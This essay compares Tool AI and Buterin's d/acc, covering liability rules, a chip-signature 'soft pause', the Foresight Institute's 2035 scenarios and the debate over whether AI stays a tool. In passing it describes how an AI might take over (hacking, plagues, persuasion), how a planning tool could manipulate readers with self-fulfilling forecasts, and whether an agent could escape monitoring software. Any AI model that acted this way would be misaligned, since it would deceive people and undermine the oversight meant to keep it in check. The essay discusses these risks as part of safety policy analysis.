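Engineers can limit the damage from software even when nobody has proved it secure. A program running inside a web browser cannot freely read the computer's files, and a phone's secure chip can protect secrets even after someone has hacked the rest of the phone. Both protections work without an official watching what people do.

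Security measures can also threaten privacy. A website overrun by fake accounts might demand everyone's passport, and would then hold a list of names that a hacker could steal or a government could seize. Buterin proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Visitors could use their phones to prove that they are unique citizens of a certain country without revealing who they are. The website could then limit each citizen to one account without collecting names.

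### Defence against deception

*My techno-optimism* treats protection against lies as a separate field, "info-defense", in which a large group has to work out what is true. It does so because people often disagree about who is lying in a political argument, while almost everyone agrees who the attacker is when someone empties a wallet. Whoever gets to decide who is lying also gains power over speech.

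Community Notes does this without appointing a judge. Users write notes and rate one another's, and software uses the ratings to estimate which users tend to agree. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + match between the rater's and the note's viewpoints

If the left likes a note and the right dislikes it, the last term explains the pattern, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, shared politics cannot explain the ratings, so the score rises. X shows the note to everyone once the score passes a threshold. A party therefore can't easily get a note shown by sending in thousands of supporters. But a true correction may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

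A prediction market rewards people for being right about the future. Traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases. A price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. Someone with good reason to believe the chance is 80 per cent can buy at 60 cents and expect to make 20 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price up. The price is less reliable when few people trade, as with most obscure questions. Buterin suggests AI systems could trade in those markets.

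He admits that calling all such tools defence is a stretch. Pol.is, for example, helps groups that disagree find statements they both accept, even if nobody is attacking anyone. He calls this "democracy acceleration".

### How defence would work against AI

An AI would need some means of taking over the world, and Buterin considers three: hacking into computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Secure software, protection against disease and defence against deception would each make one of these harder, whether the attacker was an AI acting alone or a person using AI.

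The list leaves out how people could lose control by deferring to AI. The chief executive in Aguirre's example loses control by approving whatever the AI recommends, and none of these defences would prevent that, because it involves no cyberattack, pandemic or deception.

Buterin shares this worry. He fears that even friendly superintelligent AI would leave humans as little more than pets, and he doubts that people using tools by hand could compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He would therefore follow today's AI tools with brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals directly between a brain and a machine. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or even run their minds on computers. He says the later stages "get weird". They also depend on technologies that could arrive long after superintelligence.

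### Liability and an emergency brake

Some of Buterin's critics in AI safety thought d/acc would be too slow. They agreed that people could build all these defences given fifty years, but thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three more years after that. In 2025 Buterin explained which rules he would support if the critics were right.

Buterin distrusts rules that fit only current technology. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then trained its V3 model for about $6 million, and developers began to shift computing from training models to running them. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from AI rules, and he considers those forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

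Liability does not depend on such thresholds. Buterin would start with users because he expects their liability to steer AI in the direction he favours, according to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist. If a company has to pay for its AI's mistakes, it will prefer a system that checks with its staff to one that acts on its own, and developers will build what it wants to buy. Holding the owners of hacked equipment liable would also give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security. But armies can often escape lawsuits, and a court could not award damages if a catastrophe killed everyone.

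Buterin would support a "soft pause" if he decided that liability was too weak. Governments would prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it keep running only if it receives three digital signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one body would have no military ties, and any of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not quietly exempt a favoured company or army.

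Unlike Aguirre's caps, which would always apply, Buterin's brake would normally be inactive. Buterin would also exempt consumer devices, so that people's laptops would not need surveillance chips. A pause would cut the largest projects to between 1% and 10% of their usual computing power, which he thinks could determine who wins a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

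The delay would also give people time to build defences. Windows Central quotes Buterin as saying that a year in "wartime mode" could be "worth a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency". That ratio is a guess, though the Covid vaccines showed how much faster people can work in an emergency. Buterin sees both the brake and liability as temporary measures, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

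Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site, reports that one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. Another obstacle is that chips already in use lack the secure component, so this version of the pause would work properly only after data centres had replaced most of them. Buterin still supported the idea in December 2025, when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that Buterin wanted policymakers to prepare an emergency cut instead of slowing AI immediately.

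### Ethereum, agents and the debate with Verdon

On 9 February 2026, Buterin posted a long statement on X about Ethereum and AI. According to Crypto News Navigator, he was replying to Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, whose focus on AGI he considered too narrow. A report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC quotes Buterin as wanting to choose "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

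Buterin proposed that AI systems use Ethereum to pay one another, leave security deposits, build reputations and settle disputes. An agent that hires another to translate a contract could require a deposit, which the translator would lose if it failed to deliver. The agents' owners would not need accounts with the same company. ForkLog quotes him as saying that these ideas are in the spirit of d/acc because they improve both decentralised cooperation and protection. A deposit can discourage cheating, but it is little evidence that an agent is safe in other ways.

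Ten days later, he criticised a developer who had described creating an AI agent. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". This objection is close to Aguirre's view, and it is compatible with a payment system for bots only if people still check what their agents do often enough to correct them.

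Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic and is better known online as Beff Jezos, thinks Buterin is still too cautious. Verdon is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He and Buterin debated on a podcast from Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, which reposted the episode on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both fear that a few organisations will control AI. According to a report carried by MEXC, Verdon sees broad acceleration as the best antidote to monopoly. On this view, rules that slow everyone down may protect whoever is already ahead.

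Buterin replied that AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four. Coinlive reports that he considered a four-year delay worthwhile, but not a 400-year one. He argued that more computing power cannot speed up approaches that consider people's circumstances and involve them in decisions. Many people might accept an even longer wait. In nine small polls he ran on social media in 2023, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone over a ten-year lead for one group.

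Buterin doubts that competition will last without deliberate effort, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. More than 70 per cent of the network once relied on a single program, Prysm, and its share fell below 45 per cent only because people worked to spread the load among different programs. He expects balance to be harder to maintain in AI, since a system that can improve itself might quickly outpace its rivals. For now, Verdon can point to open-weight models, which remain within months of the leaders even though the field is moving very fast. That could change if the leading laboratories' own systems begin to widen the gap.

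### Who pays for the defences

Some of the money came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed. Its creators had sent Buterin a huge number of coins, which became unexpectedly valuable in 2021. The windfall funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid crisis in India and later began to support medical research there. Balvi backs riskier work on airborne diseases, including rapid tests, air monitoring and the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax. It requires the projects it funds to be open source.

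Private investors are involved too. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, runs a programme for defensive technologies. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Entrepreneur First pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money from other investors.

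Companies often make money by controlling something that other people need, and d/acc tries to remove that kind of control. Buterin therefore wants better ways to pay for public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell. One is quadratic funding, which he helped develop. Its basic formula adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the total. Projects with many supporters therefore do better than projects with one rich supporter. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it is due only $100. A sponsor pays the difference between the donations and the amount due, and scales the payments down if there isn't enough money.

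Useful projects are not always popular, however. Thousands of programs may rely on a piece of code that few of their users have heard of, and its author may receive nothing. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people tend to be bad at broader ones. In a study he cites, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. The jurors answer only a small sample of the questions, and competing AI models estimate the rest. The models whose answers best match the jurors' have the most influence on who gets the money.

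In January 2025, Buterin acknowledged that most leading projects in fields such as vaccines and brain-computer interfaces were still proprietary. A proprietary vaccine can protect people as well as an open one, but they depend on its owner to keep making it and to sell it to them.

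## How the AI Pathways project sets the two futures side by side

The AI Pathways project describes how a whole society might look by 2035 under each proposal, including its power supply, science and sources of income. Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042 is narrower, covering two months and one kind of threat. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the project's two reports for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. The institute published them in August 2025.

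Erkers runs the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme, which encourages people to think about futures they would want. The institute's profile describes Linda Petrini as an AI researcher and writer who works on alignment and responsible open-source development.

### One report for each future

Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts, wrote the reports and revised them after several rounds of comments. When it launched the project, the Foresight Institute said that most discussion of AI's future concerns a few possibilities, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralised control. People often mentioned Tool AI and d/acc as alternatives, but had rarely described in practical detail what either would be like.

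Each report is a scenario, not a forecast of what is likely. A scenario writer assumes certain conditions and works out what might follow. For example, a writer might assume that batteries become cheap and towns are free to sell electricity, then describe a town's power supply in ten years. The result can be useful even if the conditions never arise. On the discussion site LessWrong, the Foresight Institute called the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

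Thirteen people contributed to each report, and nobody appears on both lists. Aguirre helped with Tool AI, as did the economist Anton Korinek, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Google. Buterin helped with d/acc, as did Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, a platform known for quadratic funding, and Soham Sankaran of PopVax, one of the vaccine projects Buterin supported with his Shiba Inu windfall.

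These contributors knew the ideas well and probably kept Petrini and Erkers from misrepresenting them. But people who have spent years promoting an idea are not the best judges of its weaknesses. Both scenarios would have faced a harder test if Aguirre had reviewed d/acc and Buterin had reviewed Tool AI. There was a little crossover, since Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, contributed to the d/acc report. After the launch, Erkers and her colleagues recorded a podcast in which they asked Aguirre to stress-test the Tool AI scenario, a version of his own proposal, including whether anyone could make it happen.

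### A decade of better tools

In the Tool AI report, developers keep improving AI but limit its agency, meaning how far it pursues goals on its own. According to the website of Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* project, these systems are often narrow in scope and speed up progress without replacing human judgement. For example, a hospital's AI might read a scan and suggest a diagnosis, and a doctor would decide on the treatment. Petrini and Erkers explore whether such systems could bring many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

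This future depends on a choice to "scale tools, not agents", and someone has to enforce that choice. Without rules such as Aguirre's compute caps and liability, companies selling agents could end the scenario well before 2035.

Petrini and Erkers also consider who would receive the money that AI earns, which compute caps do not address. In their scenario, national and regional "capital dividend funds" own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. The funds pay dividends to citizens, so people who lost their jobs to automation would still get some income from it.

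The report calls these payments "universal basic capital". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* uses that term for a different policy, in which a government gives people their own assets, such as shares, and they live off the dividends. The scenario is closer to what Epoch AI calls a sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns the assets and passes on the dividends. Alaska has had such a fund since 1976. The fund invests part of the state's income from oil and minerals, and most residents receive a yearly payment, but they cannot sell the shares it holds or vote with them.

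That difference affects who holds power. A citizen who owned shares in an AI company could help choose its directors, but might sell the shares in a bad month and lose the income from them, unless the government restricted sales. A public fund protects people from that mistake, but its managers cast the votes instead. If the fund were large, they would have a good deal of influence over the companies that ran the country's AI.

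The payments might also be small. Suppose an American fund owned $10 trillion of shares and paid out 3 per cent a year. Each of the country's 340 million people would receive about $880. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would need about $136 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. AI companies might eventually become valuable enough to support payments on that scale, especially if their machines did most of the work people do now, but until then most people would still need wages.

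Poverty remains a problem in the scenario. On 20 August 2025, Denkenberger, a user of the EA Forum, took a more hopeful view in a comment on the Foresight Institute's launch post. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He expected demand for physical work to rise as AI took over office work, and thought this should lift most people out of poverty until robots filled nearly all the physical jobs too. But the funds in the scenario already own fleets of robots, so this improvement may not last long.

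The robots also complicate the idea of a tool. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, which lists AI Pathways among projects that offer hopeful visions, summarises the Tool AI future as one in which AI speeds up progress "without replacing humans". But an automated factory replaces its workers even if its machines are narrow and stay under human direction, as Aguirre wants. The dividend funds would compensate those workers for lost wages but would not restore the bargaining power they had when employers needed them.

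### A decade of local defences

In the d/acc report, progress comes from many groups that coordinate using infrastructure that protects privacy and can withstand shocks. Electricity is the clearest example. A microgrid is a small network of power sources, batteries and customers that can run separately from the main grid. In the scenario, it stays connected on ordinary days and earns money by storing electricity when the price is low, selling it when the price is high, and charging the grid's operator for help in balancing supply and demand. If the main grid fails, the microgrid immediately disconnects and supplies its own customers, which engineers call islanding.

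Microgrids have helped in disasters. Hurricane Helene cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses in western North Carolina in September 2024, and tens of thousands still had none more than a week later. Scientific American's *How Tiny Energy Grids Help Towns Weather Hurricanes, Wildfires, and More* reports that Hot Springs, a small mountain town, restored power to critical facilities with a microgrid. The microgrid belongs to Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, so the town has local protection that it doesn't control, and in that respect resembles Buterin's castle more than a Swiss canton.

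Buterin raises the problem of who will pay for protection before a disaster. A microgrid partly avoids this problem because it also earns money in normal times. Suppose a town buys 1,000 kilowatt-hours at midday for 5 cents each, stores them in a battery, and loses a tenth of the energy in storage. If it sells the remaining 900 in the evening for 20 cents each, it spends $50 and receives $180, leaving $130 a day towards the cost of the equipment.

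After the evening sale, though, the battery is empty. If a storm brings down the main grid that night, the battery can't supply a clinic that needs 50 kilowatts, whereas a full battery would have kept the clinic running for 18 hours. The town could hold half the charge in reserve, but its income would fall to $65. A community that relies more on the battery for money may therefore have less protection when the power fails. Denkenberger added that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity.

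In the future Petrini and Erkers describe, towns stay connected to the main grid, and the most successful projects pay for themselves by selling it useful services. Staying connected also keeps everyone else's bills down. If a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and 100,000 households share the bill equally, each pays $1,000. If the richest 20,000 leave, the remaining 80,000 have to pay $1,250 each, which gives more of them a reason to leave.

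AI manages much of this system. Software predicts how much electricity people will need and shifts demand between the main grid, community batteries and parked electric cars. Some of these adjustments have to happen within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Aguirre could accept such software fairly easily because, although it acts alone, it does only one job.

Food follows a similar pattern. Large farms still grow most of it, while local container farms, which raise crops indoors in converted shipping containers, and cooperatives that save and share seeds provide a minimum supply if deliveries stop. The two kinds of protection can conflict. Denkenberger pointed out that indoor crops need lamps, and in a long blackout a town would have to choose between powering them and running its clinic.

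Scientists in this future divide their careers among several kinds of work. A biologist might teach at a university, publish open designs for air sensors, advise a company and take part in prediction markets on whether other researchers' results will hold up. If one employer or funder dropped her, she could carry on working. Denkenberger doubted that this would suit many people, since most scientists would rather specialise. Scientists would also have to spend time satisfying the people behind each source of income.

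Petrini and Erkers call the main unresolved problem "resilience inequality". Well-off communities can pay for backup systems that last several days, while poorer regions remain vulnerable whenever the grid fails. Some defences, such as an air filter in a rich district's school, also give the poor district next door a little protection, because fewer children carry a virus home. But a battery protects only the people connected to it, which also makes it easier to finance, since the owner can bill them for the electricity. Defences that pay for themselves may therefore be the most likely to leave poorer places unprotected.

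### The two futures on the same dimensions

Entries marked "authors" in this table come from Petrini and Erkers. Those marked "inferred" follow from their descriptions or from the arguments of Aguirre and Buterin.

| | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To 2035 (authors) | To 2035 (authors) |
| Type of technology | Powerful, controllable AI with limited agency (authors) | Defensive technology, coordination tools and infrastructure that protects privacy (authors) |
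| What makes it possible | A choice to scale tools instead of agents (authors); rules that stop rivals from selling agents (inferred) | Cheaper equipment and new income from local power (authors); donors or governments that pay for defences without customers (inferred) |
| Daily life | Professionals consult AI and make the important decisions (inferred) | Communities have backup power and some local food (authors) |
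| Science | AI speeds up research without replacing human judgement (authors) | Researchers combine university, open-source, market and commercial work (authors) |
| Economy | Public funds pay citizens dividends from AI and robots (authors) | Communities sell energy storage and other services to the grid (authors) |
| AI that acts alone | Narrow systems, such as factory robots (inferred) | Software that balances electricity supply and demand (authors), without approval of each step (inferred) |
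| Who gains power | Regulators and the managers of large funds (inferred) | Local groups, especially those with money (inferred) |
| Unresolved problem | Poverty (authors) | A gap between protected and vulnerable communities (authors) |

Most of these entries are compatible. A country could pay dividends from a public fund and also build microgrids, and the two policies might help each other if the fund invested in batteries for poorer towns. Erkers discusses combining the pathways in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The entries on power are harder to reconcile, because the rules that keep AI a tool need a strong enforcer and d/acc is partly an attempt to do without one.

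### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The Foresight Institute worked with it to publish questions about important milestones in each scenario. A competition that ended in November 2025 offered a total of $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments, judged on good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. The questions remain open for forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios end. The project's website does not show the probabilities that forecasters have given.

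Even if each milestone in a scenario is likely, the scenario as a whole may not be. If it depends on five independent milestones, each with a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five is only about 8 per cent. The figure rises if the milestones tend to happen together, as cheap batteries and widespread microgrids probably would. A milestone can also occur without the rest of its scenario. Batteries may become cheap while companies race to build AGI, so a forecaster who correctly predicted cheap batteries would have learned little about d/acc.

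Conditional questions would be more useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends asking how a forecast changes under different investments, strategies or diplomatic conditions. For example, forecasters could estimate how many people will live in poverty in 2035 if governments restrict AI agents by 2028, and how many if they don't. The difference between the two estimates would help governments decide whether to restrict agents. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried something closer to this in 2023, at a workshop also called AI Pathways. Professional forecasters and subject experts combined scenarios with probabilities to look for policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

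### What the experts preferred

Petrini and Erkers write that "nearly every expert interviewed for this project preferred" a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. If that includes the people they interviewed about d/acc, many of whom have spent years working on decentralised technology, the result is striking. Some of the Tool AI contributors worked for Anthropic, DeepMind and Google, which have a commercial interest in agents, so they were not simply favouring their employers' products.

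But the institute chose its contributors for their knowledge of one scenario or the other, and different experts might have answered differently. The phrase "nearly every" also gives no exact number. Most importantly, the finding does not specify the alternative. Someone who prefers Tool AI to an uncontrolled race towards AGI may still prefer d/acc to Tool AI, or want both.

The finding surprised Denkenberger because his own surveys had given a very different impression. A ban on AI agents received one vote out of 39 on the EA Forum and had little support on LessWrong. He acknowledged that his wording implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have been more popular.

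Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a great solution for the time being. She thought their reactions might have been very different if the interviewers had described it as "locked in forever". As she understood them, they wanted to preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. People could still develop AGI later, once they had adapted to Tool AI and built institutions that could handle something more powerful, but they might not be able to undo the release of an uncontrollable AGI.

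The survey is weak evidence against Tool AI for other reasons too. Thirty-nine people who chose to answer a forum poll are not a representative sample of the public, or even of the forum. If each person could vote for only one of several policies, the result counts only those who preferred a ban, not those who would have accepted it as a second choice. A ban on agents is also stricter than both Aguirre's proposal and the scenario, which limits agency without removing it.

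Erkers's reply answers the survey but leaves a gap in the scenario. If Tool AI is a temporary stage, someone has to decide when it ends, and Petrini and Erkers's experts may have had quite different endings in mind. One might lift the limits once engineers could prove that an AGI would always obey a shutdown order, while another might wait until most countries had voted for it. The same expert could support a five-year delay and oppose a fifty-year one, so near-unanimous support for an interim policy can hide serious disagreement about how long it should last.

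### A comparison without the default future

On the project's website, the institute invites readers to choose which of the two futures they would most like to help bring about. It does not describe a third future in which the race to AGI continues. This omission fits the aim of describing desirable futures, which the Future of Life Institute considers scarce, but it makes the drawbacks of each proposal hard to judge.

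Some poverty remains under Tool AI, and how much that counts against the scenario depends on the alternative. If the default race would leave twice as many people poor in 2035, Tool AI looks good on that measure. If AGI would produce enough abundance for governments to end poverty easily, the same number of poor people would count heavily against Tool AI. The gap between resilient and vulnerable communities raises the same difficulty. Rich hospitals already own generators that poor ones can't afford, so d/acc might widen an existing gap or narrow it by making batteries cheaper for everyone. Petrini and Erkers identify both problems, but nobody can tell how much of either to blame on the proposal without describing what would have happened otherwise.

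Other scenario writers have included less welcome futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) includes corporate consolidation and geopolitical competition among its five scenarios. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* covers five futures that British officials also put to members of the public. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers a hopeful plan, in contrast to the group's earlier story of a disastrous race.

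*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns planners against relying on comfortable futures. It recommends scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. It also recommends triggers, observable events that should prompt planners to revise their assumptions. Two examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help and the automation of more than half of AI research, either of which would be a reason to stop planning on a long timeline.

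Similar triggers would make the two pathways easier to use. A government following the Tool AI pathway could track how many large companies let AI agents spend money without approval. If most did by 2028, the plan to avoid building such agents would have failed, and the government would need a plan to restrain those already at work. A government following the d/acc pathway could count how many of its poorest towns can keep a clinic running through a three-day blackout.

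## Whether AI can be kept a tool

Critics of Tool AI have argued since 2012 that AI will not stay a tool for long. Some think that a system able to find excellent plans already works much like an agent internally. Others think that agents will outcompete tools in the market because they are more useful, or that almost any programmer can turn a tool into an agent. These objections need separate answers and don't all weaken the same version of Tool AI, though people often group them together as "tools become agents".

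### Inside a machine that plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in a 2012 reply to Karnofsky that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their behaviour. Both need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way of finding plans that achieve it. A mistake in any of these could be disastrous even if the system doesn't execute the plan itself.

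Karnofsky described a tool that would score every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that in harder problems most of the work is finding a good way to search. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new software. A tool that outdid people at such problems would need to do original research and write its own programs before it displayed any plan.

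The display is also a problem. If a tool proposes a protein to cure a cancer, a biologist can't tell from the sequence alone whether the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could require the tool to explain its proposals, but then they need a way to score explanations. If the score depends on how accurate the reader's beliefs turn out to be, the tool could get a perfect score by announcing that a bank is about to fail, because customers would rush to withdraw their savings and cause the failure. If the score depends on how well things turn out, a useful falsehood may score higher than the truth.

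*Tools versus agents* concludes that a tool's rules for a good summary matter as much as an agent's goals. A real advantage of tools is that people can abandon a plan halfway if they dislike where it is going. But a tool that searches for plans likely to succeed will favour those that nobody wants to abandon until it is too late. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post from 2014, adds that the best plan makes good use of the best resources, which may include the AI itself. A mild form of this is already familiar, since a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot how to answer customers' emails faster may well learn that an AI could answer them.

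One reply is that a sensible designer would keep the two jobs apart. The forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* suggests that a tool would choose its answer without considering how the presentation affects the reader. In the bank example, it would forecast the bank's future as if nobody were going to read the forecast. The contributor who suggested this admits that each added requirement makes it less likely that most powerful AI will be built this way.

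Language models have since weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. They acquired broad knowledge by predicting text, and in 2023 they showed surprisingly little sign of pursuing goals of their own. General ability evidently doesn't require the kind of planner he had in mind. But developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving long problems, which makes them more like that planner.

His argument therefore doesn't show that a plan on a screen is as dangerous as an agent that carries it out. It does show that leaving out the command to act provides less safety than Karnofsky hoped, especially when people can't check the answer. But people often can check it. A driver can see the road, and a laboratory can test a protein long before any patient takes it.

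### Why agents sell

Yudkowsky also observed that much software already acts without asking permission. A car's stability control, for example, corrects a skid without the driver's approval. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed the economic side of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began years before ChatGPT. He argues that people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and that most would rather not drive.

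A human reviewer also limits how much a company gains from faster software. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the software's part becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 minutes, half of it for the software and half for an employee who checks the result. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the claim still takes just over 10 minutes, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. A rival insurer that skips the check finishes in six seconds.

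The employee may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess suits machines unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An insurance reviewer may notice that a decision is cruel or illegal even if it scores well on the company's measures.

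Branwen's more original claim is that agents also learn better. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of 1,024 temperatures a material melts at. A system limited to measurements taken at random by someone else may need hundreds of them to get close. A system that can choose its own measurements can start in the middle, rule out half the range each time and finish in ten. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but it surpassed every human only after playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when acting doesn't help.

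Much of this agency is compatible with Tool AI, because many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or which training example to study next. A developer can allow these choices and still prevent the finished system from sending emails. AlphaGo, for example, experimented only on a Go board. The argument is stronger for jobs such as running a business, where a system learns best by acting in the world and seeing what happens.

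Training of that kind may affect a system even when its maker sells it as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting to. If so, a chatbot with no power to act could still have learned to pursue goals.

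In Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), a podcast interview, however, Aguirre said that the expense of running large models gives companies some incentive to offer lighter, more specialised ones. An assistant that manages a calendar doesn't need expertise in virology. Branwen's own reading list includes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he describes as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. But Aguirre thought that market forces mostly favour autonomy and that only public policy would change this.

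Liability is meant to supply part of that policy. Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year if it works alone and $60,000 if an employee checks its decisions. Each year it has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 million of harm to other people if it works alone, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is checked. A company that never pays for the harm will drop the checks and gain $40,000. If it must pay, the expected bill is $50,000 without checks and $5,000 with them, so the checked agent is worth $55,000 and the unchecked one $50,000.

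This result could change as agents improve. If the unchecked agent's risk fell to 0.2 per cent, the company's expected bill would be only $10,000, and it would again prefer to let the agent work alone. Liability protects human review best while agents are unreliable. It also works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent.

By late 2026 the market had moved a long way towards agents, although it is hard to say how much they have replaced chat assistants. In July 2025 the host of Clearer Thinking said that people still mostly used language models for simple question answering. Aguirre said then that nobody had really solved autonomy in systems that were also intelligent and general. The leading laboratories now sell agents that can do a day's programming. Sales alone do not show whether AI can be kept a tool, because a customer may approve every step an agent takes or none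 of them.

### Turning a tool into an agent

The practical objection needs no theory of intelligence or markets. Suppose a baker has a language model that only answers questions. She wants at least 60 kilograms of flour by Friday and will spend no more than £50. A programmer gives the model this goal and four permitted answers: check the stock, get prices, place an order, or finished. The rest of the program works like this:

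```
repeat:
    answer = model(goal + record)
    if answer is "finished", stop
    result = carry_out(answer)
    record = record + answer + result
```

The program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. It carries out the model's response, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

| Round | Model's answer | Program's action | Result added to the record |
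|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the stock | Reads the stock file | 20 kg left |
| 2 | Get prices | Contacts two suppliers | A: £1.20 per kg; B: £0.90 per kg, minimum 50 kg |
| 3 | Order 50 kg from B | Places the order | £45 paid, delivery on Thursday |
| 4 | Finished | Stops | None |

Supplier A would have charged £48 for the 40 kilograms the baker needed, so she has saved £3 and got 10 extra kilograms. The model has only produced text, and its parameters haven't changed. If she had read the same answers on a screen and followed them herself, she would have been using a tool, but the line that carries out each answer makes the whole system an agent.

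Programmers saw this possibility early. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work on its own.

One reply to the objection is that engineers can inspect the software around a model, which they call scaffolding. Anyone who reads the baker's program can see that it can only check stock, compare prices and buy flour. The programmer could add a line that blocks orders above £50, or one that requires the baker's approval before any spending. These protections weaken if the programmer lets the model run any command on the computer instead of choosing from the four permitted answers. The program is just as short, but reading it no longer shows what the system might do.

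Engineers can still monitor an AI agent as it works. In the discussion under Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), one reader suggested software that would check all the code an agent tries to run and everything it saves to its long-term memory. The reader thought an AGI was unlikely to escape such monitoring, though a superintelligence probably would. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was less hopeful. He expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and considered research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive.

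Another reply is that a tool somebody could convert into an agent is still safer than a ready-made agent. To convert it, a person has to choose a goal and give it access to a bank account or a computer, and that person can be slow, have doubts or face a lawsuit. Many users will never bother. But if a million people have the model and one in 100,000 converts it recklessly, there will be ten reckless agents.

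The tools could also make those agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people will build agents whatever anyone recommends, and that strong planning tools would speed those agents up when they arrive. It raises the possibility that researchers should develop agents sooner and tool-like planners more slowly. This assumes that restrictions on agents will fail. If the restrictions hold for even some years, people get the benefit of the tools and more time to prepare.

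### Tegmark's definition

Tegmark tried to avoid the problem by defining Tool AI as "AI that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and today's military AI, so his definition allows a tool to act on its own. Like Aguirre, he wants developers to give quantitative proof that they can control their systems. He notes that American regulators require a jet engine to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any hour. He would keep an AGI off the market until its maker could offer a comparable guarantee.

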